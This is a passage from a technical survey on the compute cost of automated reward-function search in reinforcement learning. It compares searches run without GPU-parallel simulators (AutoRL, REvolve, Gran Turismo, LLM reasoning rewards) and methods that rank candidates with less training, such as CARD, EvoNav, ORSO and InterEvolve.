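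The evidence that joint design is difficult comes only from one robot, one search method and the 2024 version of GPT-4. Newer methods already search over more than the reward function. Each LIMEN candidate contains both a reward function and a program that selects the policy's observations. In DrEureka, a language model writes the reward function and also chooses how much to vary the simulated physics during training, so that the policy will work on a physical robot.

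Speed would still matter to a joint search, which has more combinations to test. Park and colleagues suggest larger searches as one way forward, but they note that some policies for physical robots took weeks to train even with modern simulators, which made a much larger outer search impractical.

### The limits of a count

The table contains several successful reward searches run without a GPU-parallel simulator, so reward search doesn't require one. But a count of published methods can't show how many searches would exist if GPU-parallel simulators had never appeared.

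The table also does not show how many groups considered a search in each domain. If 100 groups work on simulated robots and five work on power grids, robotics will produce more searches even if both fields are equally suitable. Calculating a rate would require counting all reinforcement learning projects in each field, including those that never tried an automated search.

Tasks that exist in both slow and fast simulators allow a better comparison. The table includes a search in Assistax but none in its CPU-based predecessor, Assistive Gym, which fits the speed explanation. But language models also improved between the two releases, and one search is too few to separate the effect of better models from that of faster simulation. A stronger test would compare the growth in reward searches across several domains as they gain GPU-parallel simulators with the growth in similar domains that still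 rely on CPUs.

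## Case reports of reward search without a GPU-parallel simulator

A count of published methods shows where researchers ran reward searches, but not what compromises they made. Researchers without a GPU-parallel simulator usually had to limit something, such as the form of the reward function, the length of each training run or the number of candidates.

### Evolving reward programs in grid worlds

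The first searches over reward programs predate GPU-parallel robot simulators by a decade. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) looked for reward functions that help an agent learn better than the obvious reward for completing the task does. The 2009 grid-world search had taken its 54,000 candidates from a coarse table of values, so someone had to decide in advance which variables the reward could depend on. A reward program can use any part of the agent's state, so evolution can find the relevant variables.

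Niekum and colleagues used PushGP, a genetic programming system whose programs keep their values on stacks. If a stack has too few values for an instruction, the instruction does nothing, so programs still run after almost any random change, though most changes don't improve them.

Random mutation therefore needs many candidates, which is practical only if each training run takes very little time. Training in a small grid world is that fast on any computer, so the early searches could explore a wide range of reward functions. If each run took an hour, as on a hard robot task, testing 54,000 candidates on one machine would take six years.

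### AutoRL and the fixed reward template

Google researchers moved to harder tasks by restricting the reward function instead. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, trained a wheeled robot to reach a nearby goal without hitting anything. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of six terms:

$$R = \theta_1 r_{\text{step}} + \theta_2 r_{\text{goalDist}} + \theta_3 r_{\text{collision}} + \theta_4 r_{\text{turning}} + \theta_5 r_{\text{clearance}} + \theta_6 r_{\text{goal}}$$

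The terms depend on the time taken, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle and arrival at the goal. The search varied only the weights $\theta_1$ to $\theta_6$ and scored each set by how often the trained policy reached the goal. A second task, following a path, used four terms. Once good weights were found, they were kept fixed during a search for the best neural network size, because searching for both at once would have made the number of combinations grow exponentially.

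Chiang and colleagues trained the robot in a simulated space of 23 by 18 metres with stationary obstacles, then tested it in simulated office buildings up to 30 times as large, with moving obstacles. Its policies were 23 percent more successful than the comparison methods at following paths and 26 percent more successful at reaching goals.

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied AutoRL to four MuJoCo tasks, two of them with a humanoid. They trained up to 1,000 policies per search, compared with Eureka's total of 400 per task. They used 100 parallel workers, so 1,000 runs took about as long as ten runs in sequence. When a worker becomes free, AutoRL doesn't wait for the rest of the round to finish before using a statistical model to predict from the completed runs which reward weights are worth trying next. Such a model is practical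 here because each candidate is a short list of numbers rather than a program.

With soft actor-critic, each policy trained for two million environment steps. If a CPU core simulated these bodies at the 1,126 steps per second that Al-Hafez and colleagues measured for the G1 humanoid, each run would need half an hour of simulation. The whole search would need about 490 core-hours, or $20 at the price assumed earlier. Updating the networks would add to this, probably a good deal, because soft actor-critic usually updates them at every environment step.

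For comparison, Faust and colleagues used the same search tool to tune the learning algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate, while keeping the reward fixed. With soft actor-critic, tuning the reward worked better on all four tasks. The gain was 489 percent on the humanoid task scored by distance travelled, but fairly small on the simpler tasks. With PPO, tuning the reward worked better on only two of the four tasks.

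These results show that a search with hundreds of candidates was possible on CPUs in 2019, at least for a company that could run 100 workers. But the search only reweighted terms from the benchmarks' standard reward functions, so it couldn't add a term that people had missed. It also depended on a good task score. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, searching with the standard score produced a policy that repeatedly jumped and fell. Searching with height as the score produced one that rose steadily, but only to just above kneeling.

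*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes two more searches of this period, for a multiplayer shooting game and for simulated football. Both used population-based training, in which many agents train at once. Periodically, weaker agents copy the networks of stronger ones and continue with slightly different reward weights. No candidate gets a full training run of its own, so the search takes about as long as training one policy. The search produces a trained policy and a history of changing weights, which may not work as a single reward function for training a new policy from scratch.

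### Simulated driving with human judges

*REvolve* had GPT-4 write the reward functions instead of using a fixed template, but it still used many full training runs. Its hardest task was driving through a simulated neighbourhood in AirSim for 1,000 steps without a collision. The policy received four consecutive camera images and six readings, such as speed and steering angle. At each step, it chose one of 66 combinations of steering and throttle.

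Each driving policy trained for 500,000 steps, which took about 50 hours on an A100 GPU, or less than three steps per second. Isaac Gym simulated the Shadow Hand about 50,000 times as fast, although without cameras. AirSim has to render a detailed street scene for every observation, which probably took much of the time. Moving only the physics to the GPU might therefore have helped very little.

The same study also searched for rewards for a MuJoCo humanoid and a robot hand opening a door. These policies trained with soft actor-critic for five million steps, which took about 24 hours at 58 steps per second. At the MuJoCo speed used above, simulating five million steps would take about 75 minutes. Most of the remaining time probably went to updating the networks. If so, a faster simulator would have saved only about an hour per run unless the team had also switched to a learning algorithm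 suited to it, such as PPO.

Judging took much less time than training. With clips of 30 to 40 seconds, a round's 20 comparisons would take each judge about 25 minutes, or roughly four hours for all ten, while the GPUs needed 50 hours to train the policies. In a fast simulator, judging would be the slower step. Chang and colleagues, for example, trained a round of 16 ant policies in under ten minutes.

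A fresh group of judges later compared the best policies from each method. In the Elo ratings below, every policy started at 1,500.

| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1,586 |
| REvolve with human judges | 1,575 |
| REvolve with an automatic score | 1,529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka with an automatic score | 1,411 |
| Policy trained with an expert-written reward | 1,397 |

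Human judgment helped both search methods. The near tie with the human driver held only in the original neighbourhood. When the researchers used the winning reward function to train a new policy in heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver completed all of them. The researchers suspect that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward function wouldn't necessarily fix.

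The team saved compute mainly by running each search with only two random seeds. The scores levelled off by the fifth round, so the last two rounds, with 32 of the 112 training runs, added little. Even with two seeds, the four driving searches in the table would have needed about 45,000 GPU-hours, or $90,000 at $2 an hour. The team ran them on a Swedish national supercomputer, which few research groups can use so heavily.

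### A racing game on PlayStations

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that wins while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. This is a different group from the Ma and colleagues who developed Eureka. Sony AI already had such a driver, GT Sophy, with a reward function that experts had refined over a long period. Training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one A100 and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so full training runs were impractical for the reward search.

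The team cut each candidate's training from 1,500 epochs to 300, or from ten days to about two. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions and the team trained policies on five of them, so a search trained 20 candidates, a quarter of Eureka's number. From the second round on, a fifth of each policy's training data came from the recorded experience of the previous round's best driving policy. This sped up early learning but made little difference to the final policy.

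Most policies had not finished learning after 300 epochs, so the search relied on early performance to predict which reward function was best. The team trained only the winner for the full 1,500 epochs, using three different seeds. These three runs took 30 machine-days, compared with 40 for the search.

A vision-language model compared the five drivers in pairs, using video and recorded data from the first three minutes or the first lap, whichever was shorter. The search ranked the drivers from these comparisons instead of a task score, and one of the researchers wrote comments on the best driver for the next round.

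In a test with ten people who knew the game, the model agreed with people on 74 percent of pairs, and the people agreed with one another on 79 percent. The model's agreement fell to 63 percent with video alone and to 71 percent with the recorded data alone. The model was therefore a reasonable substitute for human judges mainly because the game could supply exact positions and speeds.

To decide which five of the ten reward functions to train, the search checked them against its earlier comparisons. If $n$ is the number of recorded comparisons and $P$ is the number in which the new reward function also favours the preferred driver, its score is

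$$\sigma = \frac{2P - n}{n}$$

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is what random guessing would achieve. When Ma, Subramanian and colleagues tested the check, it needed about 100 comparisons to be clearly better than guessing. A search recorded only ten per round, or 30 before the final round, so the check probably saved little useful training time. Slow training made the check more desirable but also less reliable, because each comparison required trained drivers.

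The team tested each final driver by starting it in last place against 19 of the game's own drivers. A driver failed if it spent more time than GT Sophy in contact with other cars or off the track.

| Version of the search | Policies trained per search | Searches that met the limits | Searches that beat GT Sophy's average placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates per round, human comments | 20 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
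| One candidate per round, human comments | 4 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five candidates per round, comments from a language model | 20 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments clearly mattered, since most searches without them produced drivers that broke the limits. The benefit of training 20 policies instead of four is less certain, because a difference between three successes and one could easily be chance. A group with slow training might do better to watch a few policies carefully than to train many more.

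The generated reward functions were also surprisingly similar, in that all of them rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track. The researchers could make almost any of them agree closely with the best one by adjusting only the weights. When they retrained two poor drivers with adjusted weights, one improved, while the other finished higher but had more collisions. AutoRL's fixed template may therefore be less of a handicap than it seems when designers already know the right terms, although good weights are still hard to find.

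### Rewards for language-model reasoning

The inner loop doesn't have to include physics at all. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, the policy is a language model with three billion parameters that solves school mathematics problems. The model writes four answers to a question, and the reward function scores each one. Training then makes the better answers more likely, using the difference from the group's average:

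$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Generating text and updating the model take up the training time, so a faster physics simulator would not shorten it.

Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten reward functions in each of five rounds. The researchers used each candidate to train the policy for 500 steps, at about five seconds per step including the final test. To fit everything on one consumer GPU, an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory, they stored the model's weights at reduced precision and trained a set of added parameters equal to 2.8 percent of the total. They also kept three hand-written rewards in every run, two for using the required format and one for a correct answer, so the search looked only for useful additions to these.

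With the three fixed rewards alone, the model answered 43.8 percent of the test questions correctly. Adding the best candidate raised this to 64.9 percent. That candidate counted the lines of reasoning before the answer and gave the full bonus for three or more. A combination of five candidates reached 66 percent.

The researchers ranked the candidates on the same 1,319 questions they used to report the results, which favours lucky candidates. With 50 candidates, luck in the choice of questions could add about three percentage points, and retraining the best combination with two other seeds gave 65.2 and 62.7 percent. Both effects are far too small to explain a gain of 21 points. But some of the gain may reflect better formatting rather than better mathematics, because a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error. When the researchers accepted other formats, the score of a combination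 of three candidates rose from 58.5 to 67.7 percent.

A few reward functions that looked sensible severely harmed training. One gave a bonus for correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning. The model learned to skip the reasoning before it had learned to solve the problems, and accuracy fell to 3 percent. The code ran correctly, so a check for programming errors couldn't have caught the flaw.

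The researchers also combined five candidates chosen at random, which happened to include the harmful reward function above, and performance collapsed. They took this as proof that ranked feedback drives the improvement, but the harmful function alone can explain the collapse. The average quality of the candidates rose only slightly over the five rounds.

The researchers expect the search time to grow roughly in proportion to model size, so the 40-hour search would take about 107 hours with an eight-billion-parameter model and 39 days with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model wouldn't fit on the same GPU, since its weights alone would take up about 35 gigabytes at four bits each. Harder problems would also take longer, because the model would have to write longer answers.

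Other searches that train language models face the same problem. In *Discovered, Not Designed*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for changes to a model's architecture and training code rather than reward functions. Each experiment ran five searches and took thousands of GPU-hours, although the model had only 185 million parameters. When every candidate trained on the full data, each search made only 14 attempts. With the same total GPU time, searches that first tried candidates on small parts of the data made 100 attempts each, and their best model improved more.

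### What the searches cost

The table below compares these searches with a single Eureka search, at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. For *REvolve* and Gran Turismo, the elapsed time assumes that all candidates in a round train at once. The figures exclude language-model calls, human judges and the final training of the winner.

| Search | GPU-hours per candidate | Candidates | GPU-hours per search | Cost | Elapsed time |
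|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka in Isaac Gym | up to 2.4 | 80 | up to 192 | up to $384 | under 1 day |
| REvolve, driving | 50 | 112 | 5,600 | $11,200 | 15 days |
| REvolve, humanoid or robot hand | 24 | 112 | 2,700 | $5,400 | 7 days |
| Gran Turismo | 48, plus 12 consoles | 20 | 960 | $1,900, plus consoles | 8 days |
| Language-model reasoning | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | $80 | 40 hours |

The reasoning search uses the least compute, even though it has no simulator to speed up. With Eureka's full budget of 400 candidates, it would take about two weeks on the same GPU. Li and colleagues' power-grid search also used little compute, at 11 minutes per candidate on a CPU.

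For driving, 400 candidates would take 20,000 GPU-hours and cost $40,000. For Gran Turismo, they would take a similar amount of GPU time and 230,000 console-hours, even with the shortened training. A large company or a supercomputing centre could pay for this, but most research groups couldn't. Training speed therefore limits the search in these two domains. A simulator like Isaac Gym would not automatically remove the limit, because the driving policy needs realistic images and the racing policy has to work in a particular commercial game.

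### Eighty training runs on a physical robot

A physical robot is the slowest case because it can't move faster than real time. The throughput $v$ in the formula is then fixed by how often the robot acts. ANYmal's walking policy chooses about 50 actions per second. At that rate, one robot would need the following times to train policies on 80 candidate reward functions, the number in one Eureka search.

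| Environment steps per candidate | Where researchers used this number in simulation | One training run | 80 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 million | ANYmal on rough ground, with PPO | 34 days | 7.5 years |
| 2 million | AutoRL, with soft actor-critic | 11 hours | 37 days |
| 1 million | Button pressing, with PPO | 5.6 hours | 19 days |

These times assume that the robot moves day and night, with no breaks for charging, repairs or being put back on its feet. Even if a more efficient algorithm could train a policy in two hours, 80 runs would take 20 eight-hour working days. Each run would also start with an untrained policy that makes the robot fall or hit things, and a bad reward function could keep it doing so.

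More robots would shorten the wait but would need more people to look after them. The rounds would still have to run one after another, and small differences between the robots would add noise to the scores.

DrEureka avoids these problems by running the search in Isaac Gym and putting the trained policy on the robot afterwards. *REvolve* cites DrEureka's balancing task with a physical four-legged robot as evidence that the approach is viable. The transfer relies on varying the simulated physics during training, and the language model chooses how much. If friction or the robot's weight differs from one simulated copy to the next, the policy can't rely on exact values that the real robot may not match. Too little variation leaves the policy unprepared for the real robot, while too much can make the task very hard to learn.

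This method requires a simulator accurate enough that the real robot's behaviour falls within the simulated range. The final policy can use only what the robot's sensors measure, but the reward function isn't needed after training, so it can use anything in the simulator. The task score must also reward behaviour that is safe for the hardware. A policy that makes the robot move fast by slamming its feet into the ground may score well in simulation but break the real robot.

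In 2018, Chiang and colleagues moved AutoRL's policies from simulation to a physical Fetch robot without using a GPU-parallel simulator. The robot avoided moving obstacles and followed paths more than 80 metres long without a collision. However, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner is easier to simulate than a leg or a hand because it is supposed to avoid touching objects. Walking and grasping depend on contacts, which take more computation and are harder to simulate accurately.

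The best candidate in simulation may not be the best on the robot. Running a trained policy takes minutes rather than hours, so a group can try several of the top candidates on the robot before choosing one. Screening candidates in simulation is less useful for tasks that simulators reproduce poorly, such as some work with cloth or food, and the group may have to train them on the robot instead.

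## Experiments on judging candidates with less training

A research group that can't speed up its simulator can try to use less of it for each candidate. Some methods screen reward functions before training or stop weak runs early. Others reuse earlier policies and data, or replace training with planning. (ARBO's costlier proposals save time differently, by reducing the number of candidates.)

The search uses scores from shortened training runs to decide which candidates to keep, so these scores have to rank the candidates in much the same order as the task scores after full training. They don't have to predict the task scores themselves.

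### How a cheap score can discard the winner

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For $n$ candidates without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

Suppose a search trains eight candidates for one million steps each, then continues training only the best four, up to ten million steps. The success rates below are invented and include what the discarded candidates would have achieved with more training.

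| Candidate | After 1 million steps | After 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 58% |
| B | 38% | 55% |
| C | 33% | 51% |
| D | 27% | 46% |
| E | 21% | 40% |
| F | 6% | 90% |
| G | 4% | 22% |
| H | 1% | 10% |

Candidate F gives very little reward until the robot hand has a firm grip, so its policy learns slowly at first. The other seven candidates stay in the same order relative to each other, the squared differences in rank add up to 30, and the rank correlation is 0.64. That is fairly high, yet the search returns A, which has a success rate of 58 percent, instead of F, which has 90 percent.

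The search uses 44 million steps instead of the 80 million needed to train all eight candidates fully. Keeping six candidates would take 62 million steps and find F. A correlation therefore isn't enough to decide how many candidates to keep. Knowing how often the eventual winner survives the cut would be more useful. Seed noise adds errors, especially when most early scores are close to zero.

Few papers report how well a measure that takes little compute correlates with the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* does so for the distance between a candidate and the benchmark's own reward function. This distance can be calculated from only 1,024 recorded steps. The correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. The test covered only the best candidate of each round, which probably weakened the correlation. Even so,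 similarity to a good reward function seems to be a poor substitute for training.

### Screening against recorded attempts

CARD screens candidates with recordings of earlier policies. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, which introduced the method, defines a reward function as order-preserving if

$$\min_{\tau^+} \bar r(\tau^+) > \max_{\tau^-} \bar r(\tau^-)$$

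Here $\tau^+$ is a successful attempt, $\tau^-$ is a failed one, and $\bar r$ is the average discounted reward per step. Even the lowest-scoring success must earn more than the highest-scoring failure. In practice, CARD accepts a candidate if successes outscore failures in more than 80 percent of cases.

CARD uses the average reward per step because successful attempts often end early. A success that earns 2 per step for 50 steps has a higher average than a failure that earns 0.8 per step for 200 steps, but a lower total (100 compared with 160).

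If a candidate fails the check, CARD skips training and prompts the language model for a revision. The prompt includes how often the ranking was right and the details of two of the attempts. The check needs recorded successes and failures, so the first candidate always gets a training run. On a hard task, the check can't be used until a policy has succeeded.

A candidate can also pass the check and still be useless for training. A sparse reward given only for success ranks every success above every failure, yet policies trained on such a reward almost never learned Li and colleagues' two-handed tasks. In one CARD example, on unlocking a door, the language model responded to the feedback by adding a large bonus for success and improving the reward for closing the gripper. The success rate rose considerably, but the bonus may not have been the cause.

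The tests covered 12 robot-arm tasks in Meta-World and ManiSkill2. CARD's policies matched or beat those trained with expert reward functions on ten of them. The measured saving was in language-model use. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. CARD wrote one reward function and revised it twice, so the check could have avoided at most two training runs per task.

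CARD used little training in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* almost entirely because it wrote one candidate per round instead of eight, so the result is weak evidence that its screening works. In CARD's own tests, a third revision made the policy considerably worse on two of nine tasks, and the screening did not prevent it. The similar filter for Gran Turismo needed about 100 comparisons before it did clearly better than guessing.

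The check may be more valuable as feedback. When the researchers removed this feedback on three tasks, performance fell.

### From analytical rules to full training

Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, divided the search into three stages, each requiring more computation than the last. The task is to steer a robot through a crowd of up to 20 people in a square 12 metres wide. The simple simulator represents the people and the robot as discs moving on a flat surface.

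The search begins without training any policies. It uses 100 recorded scenes, each with ten different paths for the robot. A fixed set of rules ranks the paths first by success, then by progress, then by collision. Each candidate reward function ranks the same paths by accumulated reward. The candidate's score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, averaged over about 200 moments per scene. This works like CARD's check but gives a graded score, which the language model uses to mutate and combine candidates. One generation takes minutes on a CPU.

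The candidates then go through rounds of very short training with a small policy. The language model adjusts each reward function based on the results, such as success rate and path length. In the last stage, the search trains full-sized policies with PPO.

| Stage | Rounds of eight candidates | Steps per training run | Total training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and recorded paths | 10 | none | none |
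| Short training | 16 | 8,000 | 1 million |
| Full training | 3 | 10 million | 240 million |

The search therefore makes 232 evaluations with only 24 full training runs. The algorithm keeps eight candidates throughout, although Zhao and colleagues describe the early stages as a way to pass only promising candidates on to full training. The search seems to save computation mostly by revising reward functions before full training.

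In crowds where people changed their goals unpredictably, the final policy reached its destination in 93.2 percent of attempts. CARD's policy reached it in 91.4 percent, a policy with a hand-written reward function in 89.4 percent, and Eureka's in 86.7 percent. All four policies used the same network design and training procedure.

The early stages produced nearly all of this gain. Reward functions from the rules alone led to 90.1 percent success, and short training raised that to 92.9 percent. The final stage used more than 99 percent of the search's training steps but added only 0.3 percentage points, less than the reported uncertainty. It cut collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 percent of attempts, but timeouts rose from 1.4 to 2.3 percent. A group with a slow simulator might reasonably skip most of this stage and fully train only one or two finalists.

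Zhao and colleagues report 9.2 GPU-hours for EvoNav and 36 for CARD, so EvoNav used 74 percent less. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published settings, which imply 24 full runs for EvoNav. If 24 runs fit into 9.2 GPU-hours, each takes at most 23 minutes, and 36 GPU-hours would be enough for about 94 of them. CARD normally trains no more than three candidates. Either CARD was allowed much more training in this comparison, or EvoNav did fewer full runs than its settings imply.

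The evidence that candidates rank similarly across stages is also weak. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a correlation above 0.5 between stages would make the stages with less training effective guides, but they publish no measured correlations. They rely instead on a plot in which short and full training give similar distributions of scores. But three candidates that score 90, 91 and 92 in one stage and 92, 91 and 90 in the next have identical distributions and opposite rankings. The success rates after each stage are better evidence, because they show that reward functions developed with short training also work with full training, though they can't show whether the search discarded a better one.

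### Moving training time between candidates

Candidate F would have had a better chance if the search had paused it instead of discarding it. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward function as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which of several slot machines to play next. Each play costs money, but a gambler who plays only the machine that paid best at first may miss a better one.

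ORSO starts a separate policy for each candidate reward function. It repeatedly picks a candidate, trains that candidate's policy for a hundredth of a normal run and measures the task score. Training on a paused policy can later resume from where it stopped. At the end, ORSO returns the best policy along with its reward function, which may avoid the need for another training run.

The rule for picking candidates determines how well ORSO copes with slow starters. A greedy rule usually trains the current leader and only occasionally tries another candidate at random. The rule that worked best, called D³RB, estimates each candidate's regret, which is the accumulated gap between its policy's score and the best possible score:

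$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{t} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\ell)\big]$$

where $\pi_\ell$ is the policy after $\ell$ turns of training and $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. D³RB tries to keep these totals balanced across candidates. A poor candidate builds up regret quickly and so gets few turns, but it gets more once the totals of the others have caught up.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, from balancing a pole to turning a cube with the Shadow Hand. GPT-4 wrote sets of 4, 8 or 16 reward functions, and each search could use as many steps as 5, 10 or 15 full training runs. With 15 runs' worth of steps, ORSO's average normalised task score was 56 percent higher than that of a search that fully trained one candidate after another.

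ORSO on one GPU also reached the level of the human-written reward functions about as quickly as the ordinary search did on up to eight GPUs. The researchers estimated these times from the duration of one PPO iteration. ORSO mainly saves GPU time, and a group that already has eight GPUs would wait about as long with either method, because the tested version of ORSO trains one policy at a time.

Even the greedy rules did much better than training every candidate fully, so early scores must have been fairly informative on these tasks. In a harder test, 48 or 96 candidate reward functions for the ant shared a budget of 15 full runs. Split equally among 96 candidates, that is less than a sixth of a run each. D³RB consistently found an effective reward function, while the greedier rules on average failed to beat the human-written one.

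ORSO's mathematical guarantee doesn't cover candidate F. The proof assumes that the best candidate has at least as much accumulated reward as every other candidate at every stage of training. The best candidate can still start slowly, as long as no other candidate is ahead of it. Evidence that ORSO can handle a candidate that starts behind and finishes best therefore has to come from experiments, which so far cover only Isaac Gym tasks.

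### Reusing policies and experience

A new candidate reward function usually differs only slightly from the previous one, so training its policy from scratch repeats much of the same learning. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ROSKA (2025) avoids this by starting each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random network. A larger share of the old policy preserves more of its skills but makes it harder to learn a different behaviour. ROSKA tries several blends in short training runs and uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method, to choose the next blend to test.

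When training starts from an earlier policy, a candidate's score depends partly on that policy. A reward function may score well because the inherited policy could already grasp the object, and the same function might fail with an untrained policy. A group that wants a reusable reward function has to test the winner by retraining from scratch, and by then the search may have discarded candidates that would have done better in that test.

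In the BIRD ablations, starting from the best earlier policy was not among the four features that clearly helped. Those tests kept the training budget the same, so they did not measure whether reusing a policy allows shorter runs. Cheng and colleagues' household-task search did better with short runs that continued from earlier policies, which is some evidence that reuse can allow them.

LaRes (2025) trains several policies at once, each with its own reward function, from a shared store of recorded steps. The policies can share these steps because the physics doesn't depend on the reward. If a hand moves a cube by two centimetres, the recorded positions are valid for every candidate, and LaRes only has to recalculate the reward. It chooses which policy collects the next data by weighing good results against uncertainty. From time to time, the language model replaces the weaker reward functions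 with variations on the best one, and their policies restart from a copy of the best policy.

The method needs a learning algorithm that reuses old data, such as soft actor-critic, so it doesn't suit PPO. The store may also lack the experience a particular candidate needs. If every other policy pushes a box, a policy rewarded for lifting it has few useful examples to learn from.

Sharing saves simulation steps but not network updates, because each policy still has to learn from the data. The likely gain therefore depends on how much of the training time goes to simulation. In *REvolve*'s 24-hour humanoid runs, for example, simulation probably took only about 75 minutes. If 16 candidates shared all their steps, each run would be about 70 minutes, or 5 percent, shorter. The saving could be much larger for *REvolve*'s driving task, where rendering is slow.

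### Planning instead of training

Language to Rewards (2023) does not train a policy. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* explains, a language model first turns an instruction into a structured description of the motion, then writes code that sets the weights of predefined reward terms. A planner in MuJoCo chooses the robot's actions, and a person watches the result and types corrections.

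The planner uses model-predictive control. Before each action, it simulates possible sequences of actions a short time ahead and adds up the reward for each. The robot carries out the beginning of the best sequence, and the planner repeats this from the new position. A changed reward function takes effect at once, because there is no policy to retrain.

Planning still needs a fair amount of simulation. If a planner compares ten sequences of 50 steps before each action, a trial of 1,000 actions takes 500,000 simulated steps. Judging a candidate on ten such trials would take five million steps, more than the one million that BIRD used to train a policy on a Meta-World task. For a humanoid that needs hundreds of millions of steps to learn, planning would take far fewer steps than training.

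A planner may also rank reward functions differently from a learning algorithm. It plans only a short way ahead, so it favours candidates that reward immediate progress. A policy can learn over many attempts that stepping back from a box makes it easier to lift several seconds later. A planner would miss this unless the reward function rewarded stepping back. Conversely, a planner can find a precise movement that a learning algorithm would rarely discover by trial and error.

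Another possible substitute for the simulator is a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded steps to predict what happens after each action. A search could train or plan inside this network and use the real simulator only for the best candidates. The network can make many predictions at once on a GPU, so using it in place of a slow CPU simulator could provide some of the speed of a GPU-parallel one. However, the reward functions could use only quantities that the network predicts.

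Such a model is reliable only near the situations in its training data, and a new reward function may push the policy well outside them. If the model wrongly predicts that a cube stays in the air after the hand lets go, a policy can learn to exploit the error, and the candidate reward function that trained it may rank first. The search would then have to test that policy in the real simulator and add the corrected data to the model's training data, which reduces the saving.

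### Tuning a program for a fixed controller

In *InterEvolve*, Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced policy training with a controller that can respond to new reward functions without further learning. They trained it in advance on recordings of people handling objects, adapted to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The search then looks for ways to make the controller do things not in the recordings, such as tipping a box onto another face.

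The controller has a numerical code $B(s)$ for each state $s$, learned from how its behaviours lead from one state to another. For a new task, the program applies the reward function to about 50,000 stored states and combines their codes into one vector:

$$z = \operatorname{proj}\Big(\sum_n \alpha_n B(s_n)\Big), \qquad \alpha_n \propto r_n e^{\beta r_n}$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward for stored state $s_n$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sum favours the states with the highest rewards. The function $\operatorname{proj}$ rescales the result to the size the controller requires. Given $z$, the controller produces behaviour that should lead to highly rewarded states.

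Each candidate is a short program with one or more stages, such as walking to a box, carrying it and letting go. Every stage has its own reward function and a condition for moving on. A language model writes the stages, and CMA-ES tunes the weights and thresholds. Tuning each candidate takes 192 trials, each lasting 14 seconds of simulated time. That is about 134,000 environment steps, compared with 327 million in a full run for the humanoid in Isaac Gym.

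In the main tests, a search had five rounds, including the first proposals, and used 9.5 million steps on average. Each round took 16 to 34 minutes of simulation on one GPU and one or two minutes of language-model time. A whole search took 2.1 GPU-hours, or about $4 at the price assumed earlier.

The search ran in Isaac Lab but used little of its speed. The reported times imply only about 1,300 steps per second, compared with 94,000 in Isaac Lab's benchmark for the G1 on rough ground. The search ran relatively few trials at once and also had to run a large neural network at every step. A single CPU process running MuJoCo reached 1,126 steps per second on a G1 walking task, so a desktop computer might be fast enough for a search of this kind, although adding boxes gives the simulator more contacts to compute. Xu and colleagues, however, expect a faster simulator to shorten the search substantially.

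The 2.1 hours do not include training the controller. That training makes sense for a group with many tasks for the same robot, but less so for a single task. The controller also limits what the search can find. Average success over eight types of task was 86.5 percent, but only 59 percent for kicking a box to a target, because kicks were rare in the training data.

The language model's first program succeeded in 34.6 percent of trials after CMA-ES had tuned it, and a human-written program succeeded in 18 percent after tuning. When the researchers removed the tuning from the full search, success fell from 86.5 to 51.6 percent. A program with good stages can therefore score poorly if its weights are wrong, and a search that evaluates programs without tuning them might discard it.

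InterEvolve's scores don't have to match those of full training as long as the robot uses the same controller afterwards. Two of the evolved programs, for kicking and pushing a box, worked on a physical G1 with an onboard camera. The scores are a less certain guide for someone who wants to train a new policy with the winning reward function, because they depend on both the rewards and how the program turns them into instructions. In one test with a fixed reward program, success rose from 0 to 59 percent as $\beta$ went from 0 to 10, then fell to 28 percent at $\beta = 30$.

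### Savings on slow simulators

Most of these savings were on tasks where full training was already fairly quick. ORSO ran in Isaac Gym, where Chang and colleagues needed at most 36 GPU-minutes per candidate. CARD used CPU simulators, but its robot-arm tasks need relatively short runs. EvoNav's reported figures imply that full runs took less than half an hour.

The Gran Turismo search is the clearest example of shortened training where a full run takes days. It fully trained only the winner, so the results don't show whether one of the discarded drivers would have done better with full training.

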